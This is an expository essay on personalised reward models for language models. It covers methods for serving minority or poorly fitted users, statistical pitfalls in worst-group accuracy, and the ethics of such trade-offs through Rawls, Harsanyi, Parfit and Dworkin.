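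PAFO's lead over reweighting is also small for a test of this size. The PersonalLLM minority has 15 simulated users with 20 test comparisons each, so PAFO's 75.0% against reweighting's 73.3% is a difference of five correct predictions out of 300. The five-point gain over P-RLHF is more convincing because it appears on both datasets and because the DSP minority has about 1,500 test comparisons.

Zhao and colleagues also argue mathematically that training on the specialists' predictions approximates an update that benefits every group. The argument assumes that each specialist always gives its own group's choices at least as high a probability as the final model does. That will often be true of a good specialist, but a small group may not have enough data to train one.

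### What merging the specialists gives up

The minority specialist, in the last row of the table, predicts 82.7% of the DSP minority's choices, 13.0 points more than P-RLHF. The merged model, PAFO, keeps about a third of that gain. But the specialist predicts the majority's choices no better than chance, so a developer could use it only for users who seem to belong to the minority.

The earlier detection calculations assumed a system that finds 95% of minority users and wrongly flags 5% of the majority. If that system sent flagged users to the specialist and everyone else to P-RLHF, it would predict 82.1% of the minority's choices and 77.0% of the majority's, compared with 74.5% and 78.7% under PAFO. Its overall accuracy would be 77.7%, close to PAFO's 78.1%. Detection would predict the minority's choices better than PAFO as long as it found more than 37% of minority users.

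This threshold is well below the two-thirds needed in the earlier example because minority users the system misses still get P-RLHF, which already suits them fairly well. So a better personalised model makes relying on detection less risky. PAFO is still the better choice when the system can't detect minority users reliably, or when a developer doesn't want to lower the majority's accuracy by nearly two points.

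### Unusual users and inconsistent ones

Meta Reward Modeling raises the weight of users it can't fit. Zhang and He, whose work is described in the previous section, did nearly the opposite. They divided by a predicted variance, which reduced the influence of examples the model couldn't predict. Both papers reported better results for the users who had been served worst.

Which one is right depends on why the loss is high. *One Adapts to Any* describes hard users as having "unique or inconsistent feedback", but only unique feedback gives the model something to learn. The invented example below uses a threshold of 0.75, a γ of 0.5, and the lowest achievable losses given earlier for consistent and random answers.

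| User | Current loss | Lowest achievable loss | Possible improvement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Careless | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Consistent outlier | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The careless user gets almost as much weight as the outlier, although the model could improve nearly ten times as much for the outlier. As training lowers the outlier's loss, the careless user will end up with the highest weight of the three.

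Reducing the weight of unpredictable examples would have the opposite fault in a shared model. The model predicts the outlier's choices worst, so it would learn the least from them, and the majority's advantage would grow. Zhang and He avoided this by training each model on one person's history. If such a model can't predict an example, the example is probably noisy or uninformative, and ignoring it doesn't favour anybody else.

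A developer should give unusual people more weight when training the shared parts of a model, and give noisy answers less weight when fitting the part specific to each person. Meta Reward Modeling could do both, since it already separates the two steps. As with groups in worst-group training, it would also work better if it weighted users by how much their loss could fall instead of how high it is now.

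### Asking badly served people more questions

Extra weight can't add information that is missing from the data. If a person has given three answers, counting them five times as much mostly teaches the model to memorise those three. A developer who can pay for more human judgments can instead collect them from the people the model is most often wrong about.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to give badly served users extra weight in training. A language model predicts each person's choices from their profile, and these predictions are the labels for most of the training data. The developer can pay for real answers to only some of the comparisons, say 20%, and has to decide which ones.

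The method scores each person from 0 to 1 by how accurate their labels are. This score U is one minus the average squared error, and a real answer counts as having no error. The value of asking person i one more question is approximately

(s/M) × w_i × (U_i + 0.5)^(ρ − 1),

where M is the number of comparisons per person and s is the expected squared error of the predicted label. The weight w_i lets a developer give priority to a chosen group. The number ρ, unrelated to the ρ in Meta Reward Modeling, controls the priority for people whose labels are currently poor. At 1 there is no such priority, and lower values make it stronger.

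Nobody knows s before asking the question, so the method estimates it by comparing the first model with three others. If the first model gives a choice a probability of 80% and the others average 30%, s is 0.3 × 0.2² + 0.7 × 0.8² = 0.46. If the others also average 80%, s is 0.16. The method repeatedly picks the question with the highest value and updates that person's score. Ding and colleagues prove that this produces the best possible set of questions if the estimates are right.

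The method was tested on simulated people from several regions. The table shows average label quality, in percent, for the African dataset. The priority group is a randomly chosen tenth of the population.

| Choice of questions | Everyone | Worst tenth | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random 20% | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Best 20%, no priorities | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
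| Best 20%, with both priorities | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

The worst tenth gained over ten points even without any priority for badly served people, because the method found the comparisons on which the predicted labels were probably wrong. Lowering ρ from 1 to −5 without favouring a chosen group added only 0.08 to 0.29 points for the worst tenth across the four main datasets. This is partly because the formula gives a person with a score of 0.77 only 26% more priority than one with a score of 0.82, so a large difference in s matters much more.

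The benefits carried over to a policy trained on the resulting labels. With both priorities, real answers to 20% of the comparisons produced 75% to 86% of the average improvement that real answers to all of them would have. Choosing the comparisons the first model was least certain about produced 40% to 49%. The gaps are small in absolute terms, however. The method beat its strongest competitor by 0.3 to 0.5 points on average and 0.7 to 1.3 points for the worst tenth. Changing the priorities hardly affected the trained policy, with results under four settings within 0.13 points of each other on the two datasets tested.

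Thirteen people also ranked the trained policies' responses by how well they suited a described person, rather than by their own preferences. On average, they ranked the method's responses about as highly as those of a policy trained on real answers to every comparison, although that policy's responses came first more often (38% of the time against 27%).

The estimate of s has two weaknesses that matter for outliers. If all four models give the majority's choice a probability of 90%, s is only 0.09. But if the person actually makes the opposite choice nine times in ten, the true expected error is 0.73. This person would be classed as well served and get very few questions. Someone with no real preference may get too many. If the other models correctly put the chance of either choice at 50%, s is at least 0.25, so this person may keep getting questions even though their answers contain no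 useful information. Asking some random questions would help with the first problem, and repeating some questions would help with the second.

### What the worst tenth would score by chance

The experiment selects the worst tenth of PRISM users by their test results, so the group includes people who were unlucky as well as people whom the model serves badly. Even the best method is only 37.9% accurate for this group, but that does not necessarily mean it predicts these people's choices worse than a coin flip.

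Suppose the model's true accuracy is 65% for everyone, and each person has ten test comparisons. Purely by chance, the model will predict seven or eight correctly for some people and only three or four for others. Measured accuracy would average 37% among the tenth of people with the fewest correct predictions.

Whether this explains the PRISM result depends on the number of test comparisons per person, which *One Adapts to Any* doesn't give. It follows the procedure of Bose and colleagues, who used about half of each person's conversations for adaptation and the rest for testing. They report 3.87 adaptation examples per new user, which suggests about four for testing as well.

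The later experiment, however, must have used more than four test comparisons per user. With only four, the worst tenth of users would score 21% by chance, and any real differences between users would lower that further, but the published figure is 37.9%. The version of PRISM used by Lee and colleagues has about three comparisons per conversation. The average person in the later experiment had six conversations, so half of those conversations would provide nine or ten comparisons.

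The table compares the published results for new PRISM users with the results expected if every user had a true accuracy of 65% and ten test comparisons.

| Users with the lowest accuracy | Published | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 37.9% | 37.4% |
| Worst 20% | 43.9% | 43.7% |
| Worst 50% | 53.2% | 52.8% |

The figures match almost exactly, so the published results provide no clear evidence that the model serves some PRISM users worse than others. They don't prove that it serves everyone equally well either, because the number of test comparisons is an estimate and probably varies between people. If each person had 20 comparisons, the worst tenth would score 46% by chance, and a result of 37.9% would point to real differences.

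Chance also accounts for most of the apparent benefit of the extra weight. Without the extra weight, accuracy fell by 0.4 points overall and by 0.7 for the worst tenth of users. But if everyone's true accuracy fell by 0.4 points, the worst tenth's score would be expected to fall by about 0.6. So the extra weight may have helped everyone slightly, without particularly helping the worst-served users.

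Averaging over 20 random divisions of the data doesn't solve this problem, because in each division the worst tenth again includes people who scored low by chance. More test data would help, but only slowly. Even with 280 comparisons per person, chance would lower the worst tenth's score by about five points. The TL;DR annotators have nearly 1,900 test comparisons each, but that experiment has only 20 new users, so the worst tenth is two people.

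A simple solution is to divide each person's test comparisons in half, use one half to find the tenth of people with the lowest accuracy, and use the other half to measure accuracy for that group. If their low scores were due to chance, they would return to about 65% in the second half.

### Real differences among simulated users

PAFO's minority results don't have this problem, because Zhao and colleagues defined the minority by its support rate or preferred style before measuring accuracy. A group chosen in advance can still score low by chance, but it is no more likely to do so than any other group of the same size.

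The reported accuracy also varied between users, and part of that variation must be chance. With 20 test comparisons per PersonalLLM user, one can estimate the chance part and subtract it. The remaining standard deviation is about 14 points for the pooled model, 10.3 for P-RLHF, 9.6 for P-RLHF with mild reweighting and 9.7 for PAFO. So the models serve some of these simulated users better than others, and personalisation reduced the differences. PAFO did no better on this measure than P-RLHF with mild reweighting, although its raw figures were slightly more even.

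PersonalLLM's users may differ more than real people do, because each closely follows one of ten existing reward models, which makes strong disagreements common. As an earlier section explained, Eldagla and colleagues found almost no benefit from individual weights in real people's choices. If most PRISM participants want similar things, a method for rare preferences can help few people in that dataset, and an average over the worst-served tenth would mostly cover people without rare preferences.

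### Checks for a worst-group gain

Similar problems affect comparisons between groups. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, studied attempts to improve a language model's worst-group accuracy by rewriting its instructions. The tasks were classifying comments as toxic and judging whether one sentence contradicts another, so the results concern classifiers, not reward models. But researchers who compare many reward models and report the best worst-group score also select both the best candidate and the worst group.

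On one set of English comments, the best of 36 instructions raised worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points. Even if none of the instructions were better than the original, the best would show an average gain of 2.7 points by chance. On the contradiction task, the best gain was 3.8 points, compared with 1.4 expected by chance, so that gain was probably real.

Looking only at the lowest score can also hide an improvement. In a test with six languages, one set of instructions raised accuracy on Amharic, initially the lowest, by 6.1 points. Accuracy on German fell slightly, possibly by chance, and became the lowest, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

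The number of groups also affects whether an improvement can be detected. When Marchenko and Somov treated all the contradiction examples as a single group, 17 of 22 optimised instructions showed a significant improvement. When they divided the same examples into ten random groups and looked at the lowest score, none did. The instructions were equally good in both cases, but each of the ten groups had too few examples to show a significant improvement.

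They recommend seven checks:

- Measure whether accuracy improved before dividing the data into groups.
- Repeat the analysis with randomly assigned groups.
- Compare the best gain with what chance would produce for that number of candidates.
- Resample the test data to find out how often the same group comes last.
- Report the number of groups and the uncertainty that comes with it.
- Report the change for the group that was worst at the start, alongside the change in the lowest score.
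- Try the improvement on another model.

The first six use predictions that researchers already have. The seventh cost Marchenko and Somov less than $2.50 per task and was the hardest to pass. Four sets of instructions significantly improved results for the initially worst group on the main model, but none of these gains held up on either of two other models. Two of the four made results significantly worse on at least one of those models.

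Most of these checks would work for personalised reward models with little change. For Meta Reward Modeling, researchers could shuffle the correct and incorrect predictions among PRISM users, keeping each person's number of test comparisons the same, and recompute the worst tenth's score. This would replace the estimate of ten comparisons per person with an exact chance baseline. They could also use half of the test data to identify the people the pooled model serves worst, and the other half to measure whether the extra weight helps those people.

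## What is owed to people outside the majority

Improving results for badly served users usually makes them worse for someone else. In the example with responses A, B and C, giving everyone C instead of A raises the minority's reward from 0.20 to 0.60 and lowers the majority's from 0.90 to 0.60. A developer can measure the size of such a trade, but can't determine by measurement whether they should make it. Philosophers and economists have argued about similar trades since the 1970s, mostly over income and medical care, and most of the training objectives described so far have a counterpart in that debate.

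### Rawls's difference principle

Utilitarians judge a policy by the total or average benefit it produces. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), rejected this because he thought larger advantages for many people can't justify sacrifices imposed on a few. His difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged the most. Rawls asks which principles people would agree on if they didn't know their own wealth, talents or place in society, and thinks they would want to protect whoever ends up at the bottom.

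The max-min objective has the same form as Rawls's principle, but Rawls limited his principle in ways that matter here. According to the philosopher Derek Parfit's summary in *Equality or Priority?* (1995), it applies only to the basic structure of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions, and only alongside principles requiring equal liberty and equality of opportunity. It also concerns a representative member of the worst-off group, not each individual.

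Rawls measured advantage by "primary goods" such as rights, opportunities and income, which he thought every citizen needs. In *Social unity and primary goods* (1982), he called it "a serious misunderstanding" to read the difference principle as maximising the well-being of the least advantaged. A reward model estimates how much people like a response, which is much closer to well-being than to primary goods. So a developer can't justify max-min training just by citing Rawls.

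His argument has more force when an assistant affects access to a primary good. Nobody's standing as a citizen depends on whether an assistant sounds warm or blunt, but a low-income student who never hears about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme, may miss out on an education. If people had to use an assistant to claim benefits or dispute a tax bill, it would be close to part of the basic structure.

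### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, agreed that people should choose principles without knowing their own position. But he thought they would treat every position as equally likely and maximise their expected benefit. This equals the population's average benefit, so the same thought experiment led him to utilitarianism.

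He illustrates the difference with someone who has two job offers, a dull one in New York, where they live, and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. A person who looks only at the worst possible outcome must turn down Chicago, however small the chance of a crash. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) answered that max-min as a standard of fair distribution is very different from max-min as a rule for taking risks, and that his reasons for the first don't depend on the second.

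This answers Harsanyi's plane crash example, but he also attacked max-min as a standard of distribution. Suppose a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. With the drug, one patient, who is otherwise healthy, would recover fully, and the other, who has terminal cancer, would live a few months longer. Under the difference principle, the doctor would give the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off. Harsanyi's general objection is that the worst-off person's interests always come first, even when that person has almost nothing at stake and everyone else has a great deal.

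Some of his other examples have aged badly. He assumes that education could bring only trivial benefits to a person with a severe intellectual disability, which disabled people might well dispute. But the objection doesn't depend on that assumption. If A and C were the only responses available and the minority made up 1% of users, the max-min objective would select C even if C gave each minority user only 0.01 more than A and everyone else 0.30 less.

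Rawls replied that max-min is "a macro not a micro principle", which applies to institutions and not to how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi answered that a society faces the same choice as the doctor when it decides which of several hundred thousand patients get priority, and asked how many people it takes before the moral principle changes. A training objective is hard to classify as macro or micro, because one decision by a developer settles millions of small ones.

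Harsanyi accepted max-min as a useful approximation in some practical work, such as studies of income tax, partly because it needs fewer detailed comparisons between people's benefits. This advantage is smaller with reward models, which provide no common scale for deciding which group benefits least.

### Extra weight without absolute priority

Parfit's priority view lies between these two. It holds that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are," but a large enough benefit to better-off people can still outweigh a small one to the worst-off. The view doesn't depend on comparing people with each other. Parfit's analogy is that people at high altitudes find it harder to breathe, and would even if nobody lived lower down.

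A developer could apply the priority view by maximising the average of a function that rises more slowly as reward increases, such as the logarithm. With the logarithm, a small gain has a weight of 1/reward, so it counts 4.5 times as much for someone at 0.20 as for someone at 0.90. In the example, for each step from A towards C, the majority's total loss is three times the minority's total gain (0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 against 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08). The developer should therefore move towards C until a gain for someone in the minority counts three times as much as the same gain for someone in the majority, which happens at rewards of 0.84 for the majority and 0.28 for the minority. Replacing the logarithm with −1/reward gives the worst-off more priority.

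Sufficientarians want everyone to have enough for a good life and tolerate inequality above that level, as *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) explains. The table shows what a holder of each view would recommend if they measured benefit by reward.

| View | What to maximise | Best policy in the example | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | average reward | always A | 0.90 | 0.20 |
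| Priority view, moderate | average of log(reward) | A four times in five, otherwise C | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Priority view, stronger | average of −1/reward | A 44% of the time, otherwise C | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Sufficiency | average reward, with a guaranteed minimum of 0.50 | A one time in four, otherwise C | 0.675 | 0.50 |
| Difference principle, applied to reward | lowest reward | always C | 0.60 | 0.60 |

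The priority view supports a weighted average, but the weights have to depend on how well off people are. If a developer doubled a minority's weight, the minority would keep this advantage even after it became better off than the majority. The adaptive weights that Srewa and colleagues tested come closer to the priority view, because they shrink as a group's reward rises. The logarithm also avoids the sudden jump from A to C that the trade-off parameter χ produced.

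If the minority is 1% of users, A is always the best choice under both versions of the priority view in the table, because moving towards C would make the majority lose about 74 times what the minority gains. A supporter of the priority view can therefore agree with Harsanyi about extreme cases and still protect a larger minority. The view's weakness, which Parfit concedes, is that no principle determines how much extra weight to give benefits to the worse off, so people have to use their judgement.

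### Levelling down

Some methods aim to shrink the gap between groups instead of improving anyone's result. Parfit's levelling-down objection is to the view that inequality is bad in itself. If everyone who can see went blind, the inequality between sighted and blind people would disappear. Someone who holds this view has to say that the change would be an improvement in one respect, although it would help nobody.

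The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts this conclusion. He thinks a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, but he wouldn't blind anybody, because equality isn't all that matters. Parfit (2012) argued that a moral theory should be plausible about which facts can make an outcome better, as well as reach the right overall verdict.

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers routinely level down, usually without meaning to. They imagine a screening system that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Its developers can lower the threshold for flagging Black patients, which catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. If detection rates are still unequal when further false alarms become unacceptable, the developers can equalize them only by missing more cancers in white patients, which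 doesn't help Black patients.

They ran a slightly modified version of the introductory example from Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, and found that it equalised the groups partly by lowering the better-off group's results. They also cite a study of image classifiers in which most fairness methods reduced the average detection rate for every group. Developers can easily miss these losses because they often report only the gap between groups.

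The max-min objective neither rewards nor penalises a developer for harming the better-off group. If response D gave the majority 0.90 and the minority 0.60, the objective would rate it no higher than C. Rawls's fuller version of the difference principle breaks such ties by comparing outcomes for the next worst-off, and a developer could get much the same effect by giving average reward a small weight. Levelling down can also happen by accident in training, as it did for the Llama model whose worst-served group ended up below its starting score.

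Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a guaranteed minimum for every group, which they call a minimum rate constraint. In a test on US census data, a standard fairness method gave men and women equal rates of positive predictions partly by lowering the rate for men. With a high enough minimum, the women's rate rose to match the men's, which stayed the same. Overall accuracy fell, but it fell less when the minimum was lower. They consider the choice of minimum a moral decision that people should make separately for each use, rather than by mathematical convenience.

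Levelling down, or taking a benefit away from everyone, can sometimes be a way to force change. During a dispute over same-sex marriage, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state's law was settled, because it wanted to extend marriage to more people. Jackson, Mississippi, by contrast, closed its public swimming pools after a court ordered the city to desegregate them, because it refused to let Black residents share them. A developer who withheld personalisation from all users because it worked badly for outliers would need to show that the delay was a way to get it fixed.

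### What detection asks of people

Rewards measure what people receive, not how the system treats them. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a count of benefits can leave out stigma, stereotyping and humiliation. For example, two users might get the same response, one because they chose it from a menu and the other because the system classed them as abnormal.

Detection also requires work from the people it is meant to help. Majority users answer about as many comparisons, but the responses they get in the meantime already suit them. A developer can reduce this burden by giving new users C, or by paying people with unusual preferences to supply comparisons before release.

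Some systems need to know a user's group, and people may not want to tell a company about their religion or disability. The system can infer the group instead, but someone who keeps asking for short sentences may have dyslexia, or may be tired or in a hurry. If the system stores "dyslexia", it has created a health record from a guess, and when few users belong to the group, most such guesses will be wrong. Storing only the request for short sentences would serve the user just as well. Even a list of requests can identify someone, though, since a rare combination may belong to a single person.

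With worst-group training, annotators rather than users disclose which groups they belong to. There are far fewer annotators than users, and a developer can pay them and ask for their consent. But the training may do little for the rarest groups. A Verfassungsblog article (2026) questioning the case for collecting disability data argues that some populations are too small, or their experiences too varied, to aggregate meaningfully. If more data can't remove the bias, it is harder to argue that collecting the data is necessary.

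The quality of the default also affects how freely people can refuse to disclose anything. If the system gives A to everyone whose group it doesn't know, a minority user who stays silent gets 0.20 instead of the 0.80 they would get by disclosing. If it gives C, they get 0.60. The user then loses 0.20 by staying silent instead of 0.60, so a robust default makes consent to detection more meaningful.

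### Inclusive design and individual accommodation

Disability scholars distinguish two ways of removing a barrier. An accommodation is a change for one person, usually after they ask for it and sometimes after they prove they need it, such as a ramp at the back of a building that a wheelchair user can use if someone unlocks the door. Inclusive design makes the ordinary product work for more people from the start, such as a level main entrance that everyone uses. Detecting users outside the majority and adapting to them resembles accommodation, while training for the worst-served group resembles inclusive design.

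The analogy seems to favour worst-group training, but the work of Jutta Treviranus, director of the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University, complicates this. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference* (2024), she argues that AI favours typical people and can ignore those who don't fit the norm. In *The tyranny of the average*, an article for University Affairs, she writes that people whom data analysts treat as noise or outliers have guided her research throughout her career.

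At a workshop of the W3C, which sets standards for the web, she described a plot of everyone's needs in which about 80% would lie close together in the middle 20% of the space, and the other 20% would be scattered across the rest. With these illustrative figures, the middle would be 16 times as dense as the edge. On a flat plot, people at the edge would be about four times as far from their nearest neighbours as people in the middle.

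If this picture is right, people at the edge don't form a group. A compromise that suits one of them may be useless to another on the opposite side, and borrowing data from the nearest neighbours will often mislead. *If you want the best design, ask strangers to help* (2018) discusses how clustering users by identity and offering standardised forms of inclusion disadvantages people at the edge. In an interview with Neill for the research company dscout, Treviranus also said that sorting people into a single static identity group "means no one has equity". Her objections therefore apply both to worst-group training with a few fixed groups and to a detector that puts every unusual user in one category.

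One way to serve people outside the majority is to offer flexibility that everyone can use. Treviranus describes disability as "a potential state we can all find ourselves in", and many features designed for disabled people also help others. People use captions in noisy rooms, so turning them on doesn't mark anyone as deaf. An assistant could similarly let every user set the length, tone and dialect of its answers. Using these settings would reveal little about a person, and no detector would have to label them.

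Harsanyi gives a utilitarian reason for settings like these. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he argues that people value free choice itself and that a moral theory should count this as a benefit. Suppose a user picks a setting that gives them 0.55 when the default would have given them 0.60. If being free to choose is worth at least 0.05 to them, the developer has no utilitarian reason to overrule them.

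Settings do less for people who don't know about them. They also cover only the differences that developers thought of, unless they include a text box where users can write what they want. A long set-up process would make the people the system serves worst do the work of adapting it. Voluntary settings therefore reduce the need for detection, but a good default is still necessary.

A single default can also deny people recognition. Someone who writes in a regional dialect and always gets answers in the standard language may read them easily and still conclude that the developers consider their speech second-rate. Better answers in the standard language wouldn't change this. Another speaker of the same dialect might find it patronising if an assistant imitated them without being asked. That two speakers of the same dialect can want opposite treatment is a reason to let users decide.

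### Tastes that are expensive to satisfy

These arguments all treat a low reward as a reason to help. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin challenged this assumption in *What Is Equality?* (1981). He imagined a man, Louis, who deliberately develops an expensive taste in a society where everyone is equally satisfied. To keep satisfaction equal, the society has to give Louis more money, which leaves less for everyone else. Dworkin thought this was unfair, because he believed people are entitled to a fair share of resources and should pay for their own tastes. He made exceptions for disabilities and for cravings that people wish they didn't have.

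Max-min training can make most users much worse off for a small gain to people who are hard to please. Suppose 2% of users are connoisseurs who are hard to please. Response A gives them a reward of 0.30 and everyone else 0.90, while response D gives them 0.35 and everyone else 0.50. The max-min objective selects D because it raises the lowest reward by 0.05. Minimax regret selects A because it leaves the connoisseurs only 0.05 below their best available reward, while D leaves everyone else 0.40 below theirs. The logarithmic version of the priority view also selects A. Neither response gives the connoisseurs 0.50, so a developer who guarantees that minimum also needs a rule for people whom no available response can satisfy.

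How much one user's taste burdens others depends on the system's design. Answering one person in a dialect has almost no effect on other users. But if all users share one policy that can't tell them apart, it can answer that person in the dialect only if it also answers others that way. This is an argument for detection or settings, which let people with unusual but harmless tastes get what they want without taking anything from others.

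Detecting and adapting to users can still take a lot of computing time. Serving a user who wants a separate reward model and 30 candidate answers to every question takes far more than serving one who accepts the first answer. One way to apply Dworkin's view would be to give each user the same computing allowance to use as they like, with more for those who need it because of a disability.

That requires a way to distinguish needs from tastes. A blind user who wants tables described in words and a sighted user who dislikes tables may make identical choices, so a developer can't tell them apart from their comparisons alone. Asking for proof of need would make users disclose what settings were meant to let them keep private. When an adaptation takes little work, a developer should probably provide it to anyone who asks.

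Not everyone accepts Dworkin's principle. Parfit quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought the purpose of egalitarianism is "to eliminate involuntary disadvantage". Few people choose the language they grow up with or the style of explanation they find easiest to follow. If what matters is whether people chose their tastes, most users with unusual preferences about an assistant have a better claim than Louis does.

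### Preferences for harm to others

Some preferences have no claim to be satisfied, however strongly people hold them. Harsanyi wanted social decisions to reflect what people prefer, but he excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else. A malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but their hostile preferences don't count. Rawls reached a similar conclusion on different grounds, holding that principles of justice limit which satisfactions have value in the first place (*Rawls's Theory of Justice*, a summary of his book).

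Neither design enforces such a limit by itself. Suppose a group of annotators wants the assistant to insult an ethnic minority, and the assistant refuses. The group's reward will be low, and if it is the lowest of any group, max-min training will try to raise it by changing the policy that everyone uses. Detection confines the change to the users who want it, but the insults still hurt people if those users send them to their targets. It also lets users weaken a safeguard by repeatedly choosing the responses that come closest to breaking it.

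In *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues propose governing personalised language models through restrictions and requirements at three levels. National or international rules set the outer bounds, the organisation that provides the model can set narrower ones, and users adjust the model within those bounds. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this would be difficult to implement and enforce. Barreto and colleagues' proposal to keep the weights on safety the same for everyone is one technical safeguard that fits the scheme.

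Similar bounds would work for worst-group training if developers apply them before calculating how badly off each group is. Suppose the hostile group would get 0.90 from a policy that insulted people, 0.50 from the best policy within the bounds, and 0.45 from the shared policy. Its regret is 0.05 when the shared policy is compared with the best permitted one, but 0.45 when it is compared with the insulting one, and a regret that large could make it the group with the strongest claim.

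The max-min objective has no such correction, because it depends only on the group's reward. Even if the developers forbid every insulting response, the group may remain the least satisfied, and training would then continue to prioritize it. To prevent this, the developers would have to exclude the comparisons that express hostility before training the group's reward model, or use regret instead of reward.

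Whoever sets the bounds can also misuse them. Harsanyi wanted to count people's "true" preferences, those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. This is a sensible way to handle mistakes, but a developer could use it to dismiss any preference that seems strange. Similarly, a majority that dislikes a minority's religion or sexuality may describe ordinary questions about it as harmful, though Harsanyi's standard would exclude the majority's hostility instead. A developer can guard against both misuses by requiring anyone who proposes a restriction to identify who would be hurt without it and how, since a preference can be rare or disliked without harming anyone.
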